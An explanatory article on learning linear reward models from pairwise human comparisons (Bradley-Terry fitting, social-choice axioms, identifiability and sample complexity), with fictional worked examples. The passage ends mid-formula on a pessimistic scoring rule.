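# Learning a reward model from pairwise comparisons of a few candidates and applying it to new ones

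## What is being learned, and from what data?

A reward model is a function that takes a description of an option and returns a number, meant to be higher for options that people prefer. A common way to build one is to show people two options at a time, record which they pick, and adjust the function until its numbers match their choices as closely as possible. People judge only a small set of options, but the function can then score any option described in the same way, including options that did not exist when people made the comparisons. Companies that develop chatbots use reward models to train language models, and researchers have applied the same method to robot motion and the distribution of donated food. Fitting the function is ordinary statistics, but when people disagree, it also combines their preferences into one, a problem studied in social choice theory, the mathematical study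 of collective decisions.

### Three replies and three voters

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe a chatbot user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. Suppose that three people compare three replies to this message. Reply a makes three practical suggestions and leaves religion out. Reply b makes two suggestions and has two sentences about faith. Reply c is a bare condolence with neither. (The replies and all the numbers that follow are fictional.)

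Each reply is a *candidate*, an option that people can compare and a model can score. Each candidate is represented by a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that here contains its number of sentences about faith and its number of suggestions. The length of this list is the dimension d, so here d = 2. Reply a has the feature vector (0, 3), reply b has (2, 2) and reply c has (0, 0). The model uses no other information about the replies, such as their tone.

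The three people are the *voters*. In some systems, a voter is instead a written principle that a language model applies to each pair. The simplest theory assumes each voter has a private reward that is *linear* in the features, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them. This reward is r(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, the inner product of a parameter vector θ, which holds the weights, and the feature vector x.

| Reply | Sentences about faith | Suggestions | Reward for Voter 1, θ = (1, 1) | Reward for Voter 2, θ = (0, 1) | Reward for Voter 3, θ = (−2, 1) |
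|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The voters reveal only the order in which they prefer the candidates, not these weights or rewards. Voter 1's order, or *ranking*, is b, a, c; Voter 2's is a, b, c; and Voter 3's is a, c, b. People more often make *pairwise comparisons*, answering "a or b?" one pair at a time, than write out a whole ranking. The *profile* is the collection of all the rankings or comparisons the voters submit. Here it contains nine comparisons, three from each voter.

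The learner looks for a single θ to represent all the voters. A standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one candidate to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Its best fit to the nine comparisons has a weight of about −0.19 on each sentence about faith and 0.76 on each suggestion, so the rewards are about 2.3 for a, about 1.1 for b and zero for c. A fourth reply, which no voter has seen, has one sentence about faith and four suggestions. Its reward is about 2.9, the highest of the four. By their own weights, Voters 1 and 2 would also rank it highest, but Voter 3 would still prefer a.

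A linear reward cannot produce every ranking. For example, a reply with one sentence about faith and one suggestion has features exactly halfway between those of b and c. Its reward is therefore halfway between theirs for any weights θ, so the reply can never rank above both. A ranking is *feasible* if some linear reward produces it without ties.

### Where a language model's features come from

In the grief example, somebody had to think of the two features. For a chatbot's reward model, the features usually come from a language model, and each candidate is a prompt together with a reply. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, treat the prompt-reply pair as the unit because the aim is one function that can score any reply to any prompt, even though people only compare replies to the same prompt.

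A language model converts a text into long lists of numbers, and the list at the end of the text, called an embedding, can serve as a summary of the whole. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common design adds a small linear layer, the "head", which turns the embedding into one score. A linear layer with one output computes a weighted sum, sometimes plus a constant that cancels whenever two scores are compared. If the developer keeps the embedding fixed and fits only the head, the result is a linear reward in the same sense as in the grief example, with the embedding as the feature vector. The only difference is the vector's length, d. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list embedding lengths from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 12,288 for GPT-3.

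Some reward models do use a linear head on a fixed embedding. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) fits a linear head to an intermediate layer of a frozen model, using pairs that each contain a web caption and an altered version of it. Many developers, however, train the embedding along with the head, so *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) calls the fixed-embedding model an analytically convenient special case. That seems right because a theorem about linear rewards applies directly to a frozen model with a new linear head, but applying it to a network that learns its own features requires a further argument.

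Linearity is a weaker assumption than it may look because, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out, the reward has to be linear in the chosen features, not in the raw attributes of the outcome. If grieving people welcome two or three suggestions but resent ten, the developer can add the square of the number of suggestions as a third feature. A weighted sum of the features can then rise with the first few suggestions and fall as more are added.

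### What people use the reward for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of this method. Lambert divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the language model wrote new replies that no contractor had compared, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifted the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty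 for straying too far from where it had started. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training methods that can also include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Roboticists adopted the same set-up with far fewer features. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), the candidates are trajectories, the paths a robot or car might take, and the reward is a weighted sum of trajectory features. Katz, Maleki and colleagues note in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) that engineers typically code such features by hand and use the comparisons to find one user's weights. With a single user, there are no disagreements between people to reconcile, so the only problem is estimating the weights.

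People also disagree about who should receive donated food. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) mentions a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, in which hundreds of organizations could receive a donation and a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees acted as voters. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) lists the eight features used in that project's models, including the travel time from donor to recipient, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighborhood and the number of weeks since the recipient last received a donation. Even if the organizations stay the same from week to week, their features change, so each donation creates candidates that nobody has judged.

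Another use is recommendation, which *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) mentions along with robotics. Songs and pictures can have embeddings, as texts do, and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that each person's utility is linear in these embeddings.

### Fitting a reward as a kind of voting

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) defines a voting rule as a function that takes every voter's vote, typically a ranking, and produces either a winner or a ranking of all the candidates. With three candidates, for example, the Borda rule gives a candidate 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. On the grief profile, a gets 5 points, b gets 3 and c gets 1. Sorting the candidates by a fitted model's rewards also produces a ranking, so one can ask the same questions about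 a fitting procedure as about a voting rule.

In classical social choice, every relevant candidate appears in the votes, whereas a reward model must generalize from a few candidates, identified by their features, to all the others. Ge and colleagues formalized this problem as *linear social choice*, in which voters rank candidates by linear reward functions and a rule may return only feasible rankings, meaning those that some linear reward function can produce. Dai and Fleisig independently drew much the same contrast with classical social choice that spring. Later work such as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits the linear model to Ge and colleagues.

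Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a rule should meet on every possible profile. Two of these axioms matter most for reward models.

*Pareto optimality* (PO) requires that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the output ranks the first above the second. All three voters in the grief example prefer a to c, so a rule that satisfies PO must rank a above c. PO does not constrain the other two pairs. It is a modest requirement that every standard voting method meets in the classical setting.

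*Pairwise majority consistency* (PMC) requires the output to be the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking is feasible. In the example, a beats b by two votes to one, b beats c by two to one, and a beats c by three to none, so that ranking is a, b, c. It is feasible because Voter 2's weights produce it. The Bradley-Terry fit, with rewards of 2.3, 1.1 and 0, passes both tests here, but one profile cannot show that the method satisfies either axiom in general.

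PMC requires nothing on some profiles. If one voter ranks a over b over c, a second ranks b over c over a, and a third ranks c over a over b, then majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, so no ranking can agree with all three majorities. PMC also requires nothing if the majority ranking exists but is not feasible. Ge and colleagues give an example in which this happens even though each voter's ranking is feasible.

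### Noise or difference

Conitzer and Sandholm describe two views of voting, which lead to different explanations of why Voters 1 and 3 disagree about b. On the first view, some candidates really are better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of that quality. This view goes back to the eighteenth century, when Condorcet assumed that a voter orders two candidates correctly with some fixed probability above one half. On the second view, voters want different things, and the purpose of voting is to find a good compromise.

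Agreement rates do not show why annotators disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and careless reading or a real difference in taste could equally well account for the rest. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence, as it examines the causes of disagreement in two datasets of compared replies. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a prompt open to several interpretations. For example, two replies to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift ran to 356 and 53 words, and people differed over which they liked. Errors in the replies played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers assigned causes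 by hand and agreed only moderately on the labels, so these shares are rough, but they make it unlikely that noise explains all the disagreement.

Disagreement over values is also easy to find when the replies express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using replies written to favor either religious and traditional values or secular ones, and either personal autonomy or security. In each country, a substantial share of people preferred each side. Because the researchers built these contrasts into the replies, the survey establishes that such differences exist, but not how often they appear in ordinary training data.

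Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some answers express no stable preference, and that others come from people who understand the question differently, one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Neither view of voting covers these cases. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Repeating questions can identify people who answer at random, but not those who misread a question the same way every time.

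To the extent that the differences between voters are real, fitting a reward model aggregates their preferences, as Halpern and colleagues stress, and the loss function determines how, whether or not anyone intended it to. In the grief example, the fitted weights make a sentence about faith lower a reply's score by one quarter of what a suggestion adds. If the differences are noise, this is an estimate of the correct weight, and more data would improve it. If they are real, there is no correct weight to find. Voter 1 values a sentence about faith as much as a suggestion, Voter 2 gives it no weight, and Voter 3 penalizes it by twice the value of a suggestion. More comparisons from the same three people would not reduce these differences. Averaging their private weights, which is the utilitarian aggregate that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* defines,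 would make the penalty one third instead of one quarter.

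## How do comparisons become a score for a candidate nobody judged?

The fitted weights in the grief example come from a calculation that any statistics package can do. It starts from the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that a person prefers a to b:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The odds that a beats b are exp(r(a) − r(b)) to one, so a difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds.

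The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar formula in 1927, with normally distributed noise in people's impressions. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version at about the same time, to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The normal and logistic versions usually give very similar fits, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed the conditional logit model, in which a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the option's attributes plus random noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person chooses one option over another.

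### From comparisons to a loss

Suppose the data contain n comparisons, and let zᵢ be the difference vector of comparison i, the winner's features minus the loser's. With a linear reward, the winner's lead is ⟨θ, zᵢ⟩. The likelihood of θ is the probability of all the observed answers under the model, which is the product of σ(⟨θ, zᵢ⟩) over the n comparisons. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes this product largest. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives a sum to minimize, the logistic loss:

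L(θ) = Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−⟨θ, zᵢ⟩))

A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gives the preferred candidate a much higher reward than the other. A predicted tie adds ln 2, about 0.69. If the model gives the rejected candidate a much higher reward, the comparison adds roughly the difference between the two rewards.

As Liu, Shi and Sun point out, this is logistic regression on difference vectors. It has no intercept, because an intercept would raise the chances of whichever candidate the analyst happens to list first. (An intercept is useful if annotators favor, say, the reply on the left of the screen and the analyst always subtracts right from left.)

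The classical Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank tennis players, is a special case. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a logistic regression in which each candidate has its own feature, equal to 1 for that candidate and 0 for all others. This model cannot score a new candidate, because that candidate's only feature has never appeared in a comparison. Features that several candidates share make prediction possible. Some statisticians score each candidate by adding a personal merit to a weighted sum of shared features, but only the weighted sum is available for a new candidate.

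The product in the likelihood also treats the comparisons as independent. They are not independent when they come from one person's ranking of several replies, as they did for InstructGPT. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that the fit still converges to the right θ if the rankings follow the multi-candidate version of the Bradley-Terry model, though a likelihood for whole rankings uses the same data more efficiently.

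### A worked fit

Suppose three fictional replies to a factual question are scored on two features, the number of examples and the number of cited sources. Reply A has two examples and no source, so its feature vector is (2, 0). Reply B's vector is (0, 1) and reply C's is (1, 1). People compare each pair 30 times.

| Comparison | Difference vector | Result | Equation for an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
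| A over B | (2, −1) | 20 to 10 | 2θ₁ − θ₂ = ln 2 |
| C over A | (−1, 1) | 20 to 10 | −θ₁ + θ₂ = ln 2 |
| C over B | (1, 0) | 24 to 6 | θ₁ = ln 4 |

The last equation gives θ₁ = ln 4, and the middle one then gives θ₂ = ln 4 + ln 2 = ln 8. These weights also satisfy the first equation, because 2 ln 4 − ln 8 = ln 2. No other weights give a lower loss, because each pair's share of the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency, and these weights achieve that for all three pairs. The total loss is 53.2, compared with 62.4 for a model that predicts a probability of 1/2 for every comparison.

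The exponentiated rewards are 16 for A, 8 for B and 32 for C. These values reproduce the data, giving C a probability of 32/(32 + 8), or 80%, of beating B. A new reply, D, has two examples and one source, (2, 1). Its exponentiated reward is 4² × 8 = 128, so the model predicts that D will beat C with probability 128/(128 + 32), again 80%.

The two figures agree because D differs from C by one example, just as C differs from B, and a linear model adds the same amount to the score for each additional example. With 90 comparisons, sampling error gives the prediction a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%, but the larger risk is that a second example is worth less than the first.

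The perfect fit is no evidence against that. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* notes that a linear reward can produce any reward differences among three candidates that do not lie on one line. Two weights could therefore match any three rewards for A, B and C, up to a constant. The comparisons could have shown that the Bradley-Terry formula was wrong, but not that linearity was wrong, and the prediction for D depends on both assumptions.

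### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on reward differences, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it. Fang and colleagues describe the usual remedies, such as setting one candidate's reward to zero. A chatbot's rewards are even less constrained, because people compare replies to the same prompt and any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels. A reward model could add 100 to every reply to one prompt and nothing to replies to another, with the same loss. The data therefore give no basis for comparing the scores of replies to different prompts.

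A feature that never varies among the compared candidates has the same problem, but here it can affect a ranking. If the example had a third feature, the number of jokes, and A, B and C contained none, every difference vector would have a zero in third place and θ₃ would drop out of the loss. Models that differ only in θ₃ would therefore fit the 90 comparisons equally well. But they would score a new reply E = (2, 1, 1), which is D with a joke added, differently. Its exponentiated reward is 128 × exp(θ₃), so its predicted chance of beating C is 17% if θ₃ = −3, 80% if θ₃ = 0 and 99% if θ₃ = 3.

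Software will still return a score for E. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, sets θ₃ to exactly zero, which amounts to assuming that people are indifferent to jokes. It also shrinks the other two weights somewhat. Without a penalty, gradient descent leaves θ₃ at its starting value, so if that value was random, E's score is random too.

Features that vary can also leave weights undetermined if they always vary together. Suppose the third feature is instead the number of bullet points, and each example and each source in A, B and C has its own bullet. The feature vectors become (2, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Raising the first two weights by any amount and lowering the third by the same amount leaves all three rewards unchanged. But it raises the reward of a reply with two examples, one source and no bullets by three times that amount.

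The comparisons fix the odds for a new pair if its difference vector lies in the span of the earlier difference vectors, meaning it is a weighted sum of them, with positive or negative weights. Since n comparisons span at most n independent directions, 4,095 comparisons cannot determine all of the reward model's weights on an embedding of 4,096 numbers, even if people answer without error.

The error bound of Zhu and colleagues has the same limitation. It shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but it bounds only the average error in the reward differences of the compared pairs, so it doesn't limit the error in a direction that no difference vector covers. To make θ unique, they cap the size of the weights and require them to sum to zero. The sum-to-zero condition suits the classical model, in which raising every candidate's own weight equally has no effect. With shared features, it can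 exclude the best fit, as it would in the worked example, where the best-fit weights sum to ln 32.

These gaps matter most when a developer uses the reward to choose among new candidates, because the data may barely constrain the reward of the candidate that scores highest. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which choosing the candidate with the highest fitted reward yields, on average, at least 0.1 less than the best reward, however many comparisons people make. In the same cases, a "pessimistic" rule, which lowers the scores of candidates that the data cover poorly, approaches the best reward.

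Too much agreement also causes a problem. Suppose the majority side had won all 30 comparisons of each pair in the worked example. The weights (2, 3) then get every comparison right, with a total loss of 22.6. Weights five times as large reduce the loss to 0.4, and weights ten times as large reduce it to 0.003. The loss keeps falling toward zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so there is no best θ. Statisticians call such data separable. A penalty on large weights restores a finite answer, but the strength of the penalty then determines how confident the predictions are. Ge and colleagues, who care only about the ranking, accept any ranking produced by weights whose loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum.

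For the classical model, Hamilton and colleagues give Ford's condition for finite rewards. For every way of dividing the candidates into two groups, someone must have preferred a member of each group to a member of the other. The condition fails if one candidate wins every comparison, and that candidate's estimated reward is then infinite. Shared features relax the requirement. If D were added to the original data and won every comparison, its reward would stay finite, because the split votes on A, B and C keep both weights bounded. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* compares the effect of such disagreement to a cap on the size of θ.

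### What follows from answers without noise

If a single voter has a linear reward and never makes a mistake, preferring A to B means that ⟨θ, A − B⟩ is positive. If ⟨θ, u⟩ and ⟨θ, v⟩ are both positive, so is ⟨θ, αu + βv⟩ for any positive α and β. A voter who prefers two directions of change therefore prefers every positive combination of them.

Suppose this voter prefers A to B and C to A. The difference vectors are u = A − B = (2, −1) and v = C − A = (−1, 1). Their sum is (1, 0), which equals D − C, so the voter must prefer D to C, although nobody has asked about D. Similarly, D − A = u + 2v and D − B = 2u + 2v, so this voter ranks D first whatever the exact weights are.

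All the positive combinations of the observed difference vectors form a cone. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, proved that a new preference follows from the old ones exactly when its difference vector lies in this cone. If it lies outside, some weights that agree with every earlier answer give the opposite preference. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, describes the same process in terms of the unknown utility, with each answer ruling out a half-space of possible utilities. Aryal's framework does not require features, but without them the cone contains only preferences that come from chaining earlier ones, such as a over c from a over b and b over c, so nothing follows about a candidate outside the comparisons. The features, together with linearity, extend the logic to D.

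A linear program, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can check whether a new preference follows from a set of comparisons. Ge and colleagues use one to find weights that agree with the comparisons, requiring r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for each preference of a over b. The margin of 1 doesn't change whether a solution exists, because weights that satisfy r(a) > r(b) for every comparison can always be scaled up to meet it. To test a new preference, one adds its reverse to the comparisons. If the original system has a solution and the enlarged one has none, the new preference follows.

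The two answers imply that D is preferred to C. They require 2θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 1 and −θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 1, and adding these gives θ₁ ≥ 2. The reversed preference would require −θ₁ ≥ 1, which contradicts this. But the answers do not settle the choice between a reply with three examples, (3, 0), and one with two sources, (0, 2). The weights (1, 1.2) agree with both answers and favor the reply with examples, while (1, 1.8) also agree with both and favor the one with sources.

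Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that whenever the test succeeds, the new difference vector is a weighted sum of the old ones with nonnegative multipliers. These multipliers can serve as an explanation. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, developed this idea with the example of someone renting an office. The person prefers an office with a 15-minute commute, no gym and 400 square meters at a cost of 12,000 to one with a 50-minute commute, a gym and 200 square meters at 5,000. With a 50-minute commute in both cases, the person also prefers 200 square meters without a gym at 5,000 to 400 square meters with a gym at 12,000. Adding the two preferences cancels size and cost and shows that the shorter commute is worth at least twice as much as the gym. Since a gym is never a drawback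 in their model, the person must prefer a short commute without a gym to a long one with it, other things equal, though neither question varied only the commute and the gym.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, used the geometry to reduce the number of comparisons a person has to make. The person judges a pair only if the earlier answers leave the result ambiguous, and the algorithm infers the other results.

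The exact test fails once answers contradict each other. If answers split 20 to 10 on A and B, the original system has no solution, so it cannot be used to determine what follows from the answers. Ha and Haddawy left open how to find the answers responsible for a contradiction, and Jamieson and Nowak needed a separate, error-tolerant version of their algorithm. The test therefore suits the answers of one careful person, or pairs on which everybody agrees, but not the pooled answers of contractors who disagree about a quarter of the time.

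### When the Bradley-Terry assumption is false

A single answer shows only which of two rewards is larger, but if the Bradley-Terry formula is right, the frequencies of many answers also show by how much. In the worked example, the majority choices alone place the value of a source anywhere between one and two examples. The fitted value of 1.5 comes from the frequencies, so its accuracy depends on the formula that converts them into rewards.

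The formula can be tested because it requires that if the odds are 2 to 1 for a over b and 2 to 1 for b over c, they are 4 to 1 for a over c. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states this as a cycle test, in which some set of rewards can exactly reproduce the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The worked example passes, since ln 2 + ln 2 − ln 4 = 0. The grief example fails. For a over b, b over c and a over c, the best fit predicts 76%, 76% and 91%, but the actual shares are 67%, 67% and 100%. The formula fails there because it describes one person with noise, while the shares come from three people with different weights, none of whom answers at random.

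Xing studies another cause, which can occur even if everyone has the same values. People may split evenly because two replies are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both cases imply a small difference in reward. If differences were equally hard to notice in every pair, all rewards would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would not change. When the difficulty varies from pair to pair, the log-odds generally fail the cycle test.

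Fitting software returns a reward model even when no available model matches the true preference probabilities exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the fit is the available model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness means the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The average weights each pair by how often people compare it, so the result depends partly on who chose the pairs.

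Xing gives an example in which the compromise reverses a correct majority. Call the candidates X, Y and Z, from best to worst in true quality. At one setting of the example, 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 88% prefer Y to Z, because Z's defects are obvious next to Y. Every majority is therefore correct, but with equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z, so Y ranks first. Y gains more from its large win over Z than it loses from its narrow defeat by X. If people compare X with Y twice as often as each of the other pairs, X ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

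More data do not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial comparisons, only some of which followed the Bradley-Terry formula. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the formula held. Where the formula did not hold, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the learned rewards approached their theoretical target equally well in both settings.

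Real votes violate the formula too. Xing analyzed human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two chatbots, and found cyclic patterns larger than sampling noise can explain. Data that pass the cycle test can still produce misleading rewards. If people favor familiar formats when they aren't reading closely, and the effect of each format is consistent across pairs, a Bradley-Terry model fits their choices perfectly. Its rewards then include the effect of format, so a new candidate can earn a high score by copying a familiar format.

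## How many comparisons are needed to predict new ones?

The number depends on whether a developer wants only to predict which of two new candidates people would prefer, or wants to recover the weights themselves, which would determine the result of every possible comparison. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, show that these two goals can require very different numbers of comparisons. They measure prediction error by the chance of getting a new pair wrong, and error in the weights by the distance between the fitted and true weights.

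Suppose candidates have ten features (d = 10), each between 0 and 1, and that the true weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, as Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik assume. We want the error to be at most ε = 0.05, and we accept a probability of δ = 0.05 that it is larger.

### Predicting the answer to a new pair

If people answer without error, each comparison is a point in ten-dimensional space (the difference vector) with a label for the winner. The true weights define a plane through the origin, and the label depends only on which side of it the point lies. Learning such a plane from labelled points is the halfspace problem, which computer scientists solved long ago. If the learner sees random pairs from the same distribution as the new pairs, it needs a number of comparisons on the order of

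(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In the ten-feature example this is (10 + 3)/0.05, or 260, times an unspecified constant. The formula does not include the number of candidates, so the figure is the same for a hundred replies or a million.

When answers are noisy, however, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik prove that no efficient guarantee covers every distribution of pairs. This holds under the Bradley-Terry model and any other noise model in which people's choices approach a coin flip as the two rewards approach equality. Their proof uses a distribution with only one pair, whose difference vector is so short that the better candidate wins with probability at most 1/2 + exp(−1/ε). For ε = 0.05, that is 50.0000002%, and learning which candidate is better takes at least on the order of exp(1/ε) answers, or about 485 million. A learner who guesses wrong mispredicts every new comparison, because they all involve the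 same pair.

This worst case matters little, because confusing two candidates with almost identical rewards does almost no harm. It arises because the error measure counts confusing near-tied candidates as heavily as a large mistake. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) instead ignores mistakes between candidates whose rewards differ by less than ε. The number of rankings a person must supply then grows only as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For Bradley-Terry noise and ε = 0.05, the main term of the bound is about 1,000 full rankings, times a logarithmic factor and an unknown constant. The algorithm needs only an upper bound on the variance of the noise and works for a broad family of noise distributions that includes the normal and logistic. However, it ranks a fixed list without using features, so it cannot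 score a new candidate.

Milder near-ties do increase the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the ten features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.1. The rewards of two random candidates then typically differ by about 0.13, and the better one wins only 53% of the time. By the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression, the learner needs roughly 85,000 comparisons to identify the better candidate in 95% of new pairs. If every weight were 1 instead, the typical difference would be 1.3, the better candidate would win 78% of the time, and the learner would need about 1,100 comparisons.

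Real data look more like the case that needs fewer comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If noise caused all their disagreement and every pair were equally hard, each contractor would pick the better reply 84% of the time. But there could still be many near-ties, with easier pairs raising the average.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik also prove that the required number of comparisons is polynomial in d/ε for "well-behaved" distributions, in which the pairs are neither concentrated in one place nor absent around the origin, and extreme differences are rare. Near-ties make up only a small share of the pairs in such distributions. The theorem doesn't give the polynomial's exponent. In the example, d/ε is 200, so an exponent of 2 would mean 40,000 comparisons and an exponent of 4 would mean 1.6 billion, ignoring constant factors. The theorem therefore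 rules out exponential growth, but it can't be used to plan how much data to collect.

### Recovering the weights

A model can predict comparisons perfectly even when they give no information about the weights. Suppose that in every pair, one candidate has more of every feature than the other. Since no weight is negative, that candidate always wins, so a learner can predict every answer in advance and learns nothing from it. A person who cares only about the first feature and a person who cares only about the second would give identical answers. Their weight vectors are about 1.41 apart, so no estimate can be within 0.7 of both. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik use this example to prove that a learner who does not choose the pairs may never recover the weights, even from unlimited, error-free answers. If a new pair then trades one feature against another, the earlier answers give the model no basis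 for predicting which candidate wins.

Bradley-Terry noise makes this problem easier, because the frequencies of the answers then reveal the size of a lead as well as its sign. Zhu and colleagues use this extra information in their bound for the logistic fit. When the comparisons vary in every direction, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

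Here θ̂ is the fitted parameter vector, θ* is the true one, and n is the number of comparisons. Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the difference vectors z in the data, and ‖u‖_Σ is √(uᵀΣu), so the left side is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of the compared pairs. C is an unknown constant, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences possible under the model.

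In the ten-feature example, no reward difference exceeds 1, so γ is about 0.20. An error of 0.05 then takes 134,000 × C² comparisons. If differences could reach 10, γ would be so small that the formula would require 19 million times as many. Lopsided pairs carry little information because nearly everyone gives the same answer, but the formula treats every pair as if it were the most lopsided one possible. Ben Yahmed's *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) avoids this penalty for a learner who chooses pairs one after another. Ben Yahmed also covers nonlinear rewards and finds that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly.

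Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik extend Zhu and colleagues' bound to other noise distributions that meet a curvature condition, but the learner must still know which distribution applies. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) proposes a way to train a policy without knowing the formula that links rewards to choices, because a wrong formula can cause a non-negligible loss in performance.

### New candidates in directions the data rarely cover

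For a new pair with difference vector z, the error in the predicted reward difference is at most

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ × √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z)

The second factor is large if few comparisons varied in the direction of z.

Suppose people make 10,000 comparisons. The two candidates always differ by one unit in each of nine features, in varying combinations, but they differ in the tenth feature in only one of every hundred comparisons. If the answers are close to coin flips, the standard error is about 0.02 for each of the first nine weights and 0.2 for the tenth. Since the average weight is 0.1, the data cannot show whether the tenth feature is worthless or matters three times as much as the average one. The average error on the compared pairs would barely change if the tenth weight were wrong, because those pairs rarely differ in that feature.

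Zhu and colleagues use such a gap in coverage to argue against picking the highest-scoring candidate. Their example has four candidates, whose first two features are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The true weights on these features are −1 and 0.1, so (0, 1) is best. People compare (1, 1) with (1, 0) almost every time, which gives information only about the second weight. Only one comparison, between (1, 0) and (0, 0), tests the first weight, and it comes out wrong 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted first weight is positive, and the candidate with the highest fitted score has a true score at least 1 below the best. More comparisons of (1, 1) with (1, 0) never correct this mistake.

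Their pessimistic rule instead gives a candidate x the score

⟨θ̂, x − v⟩ − f √( (x − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − v) )

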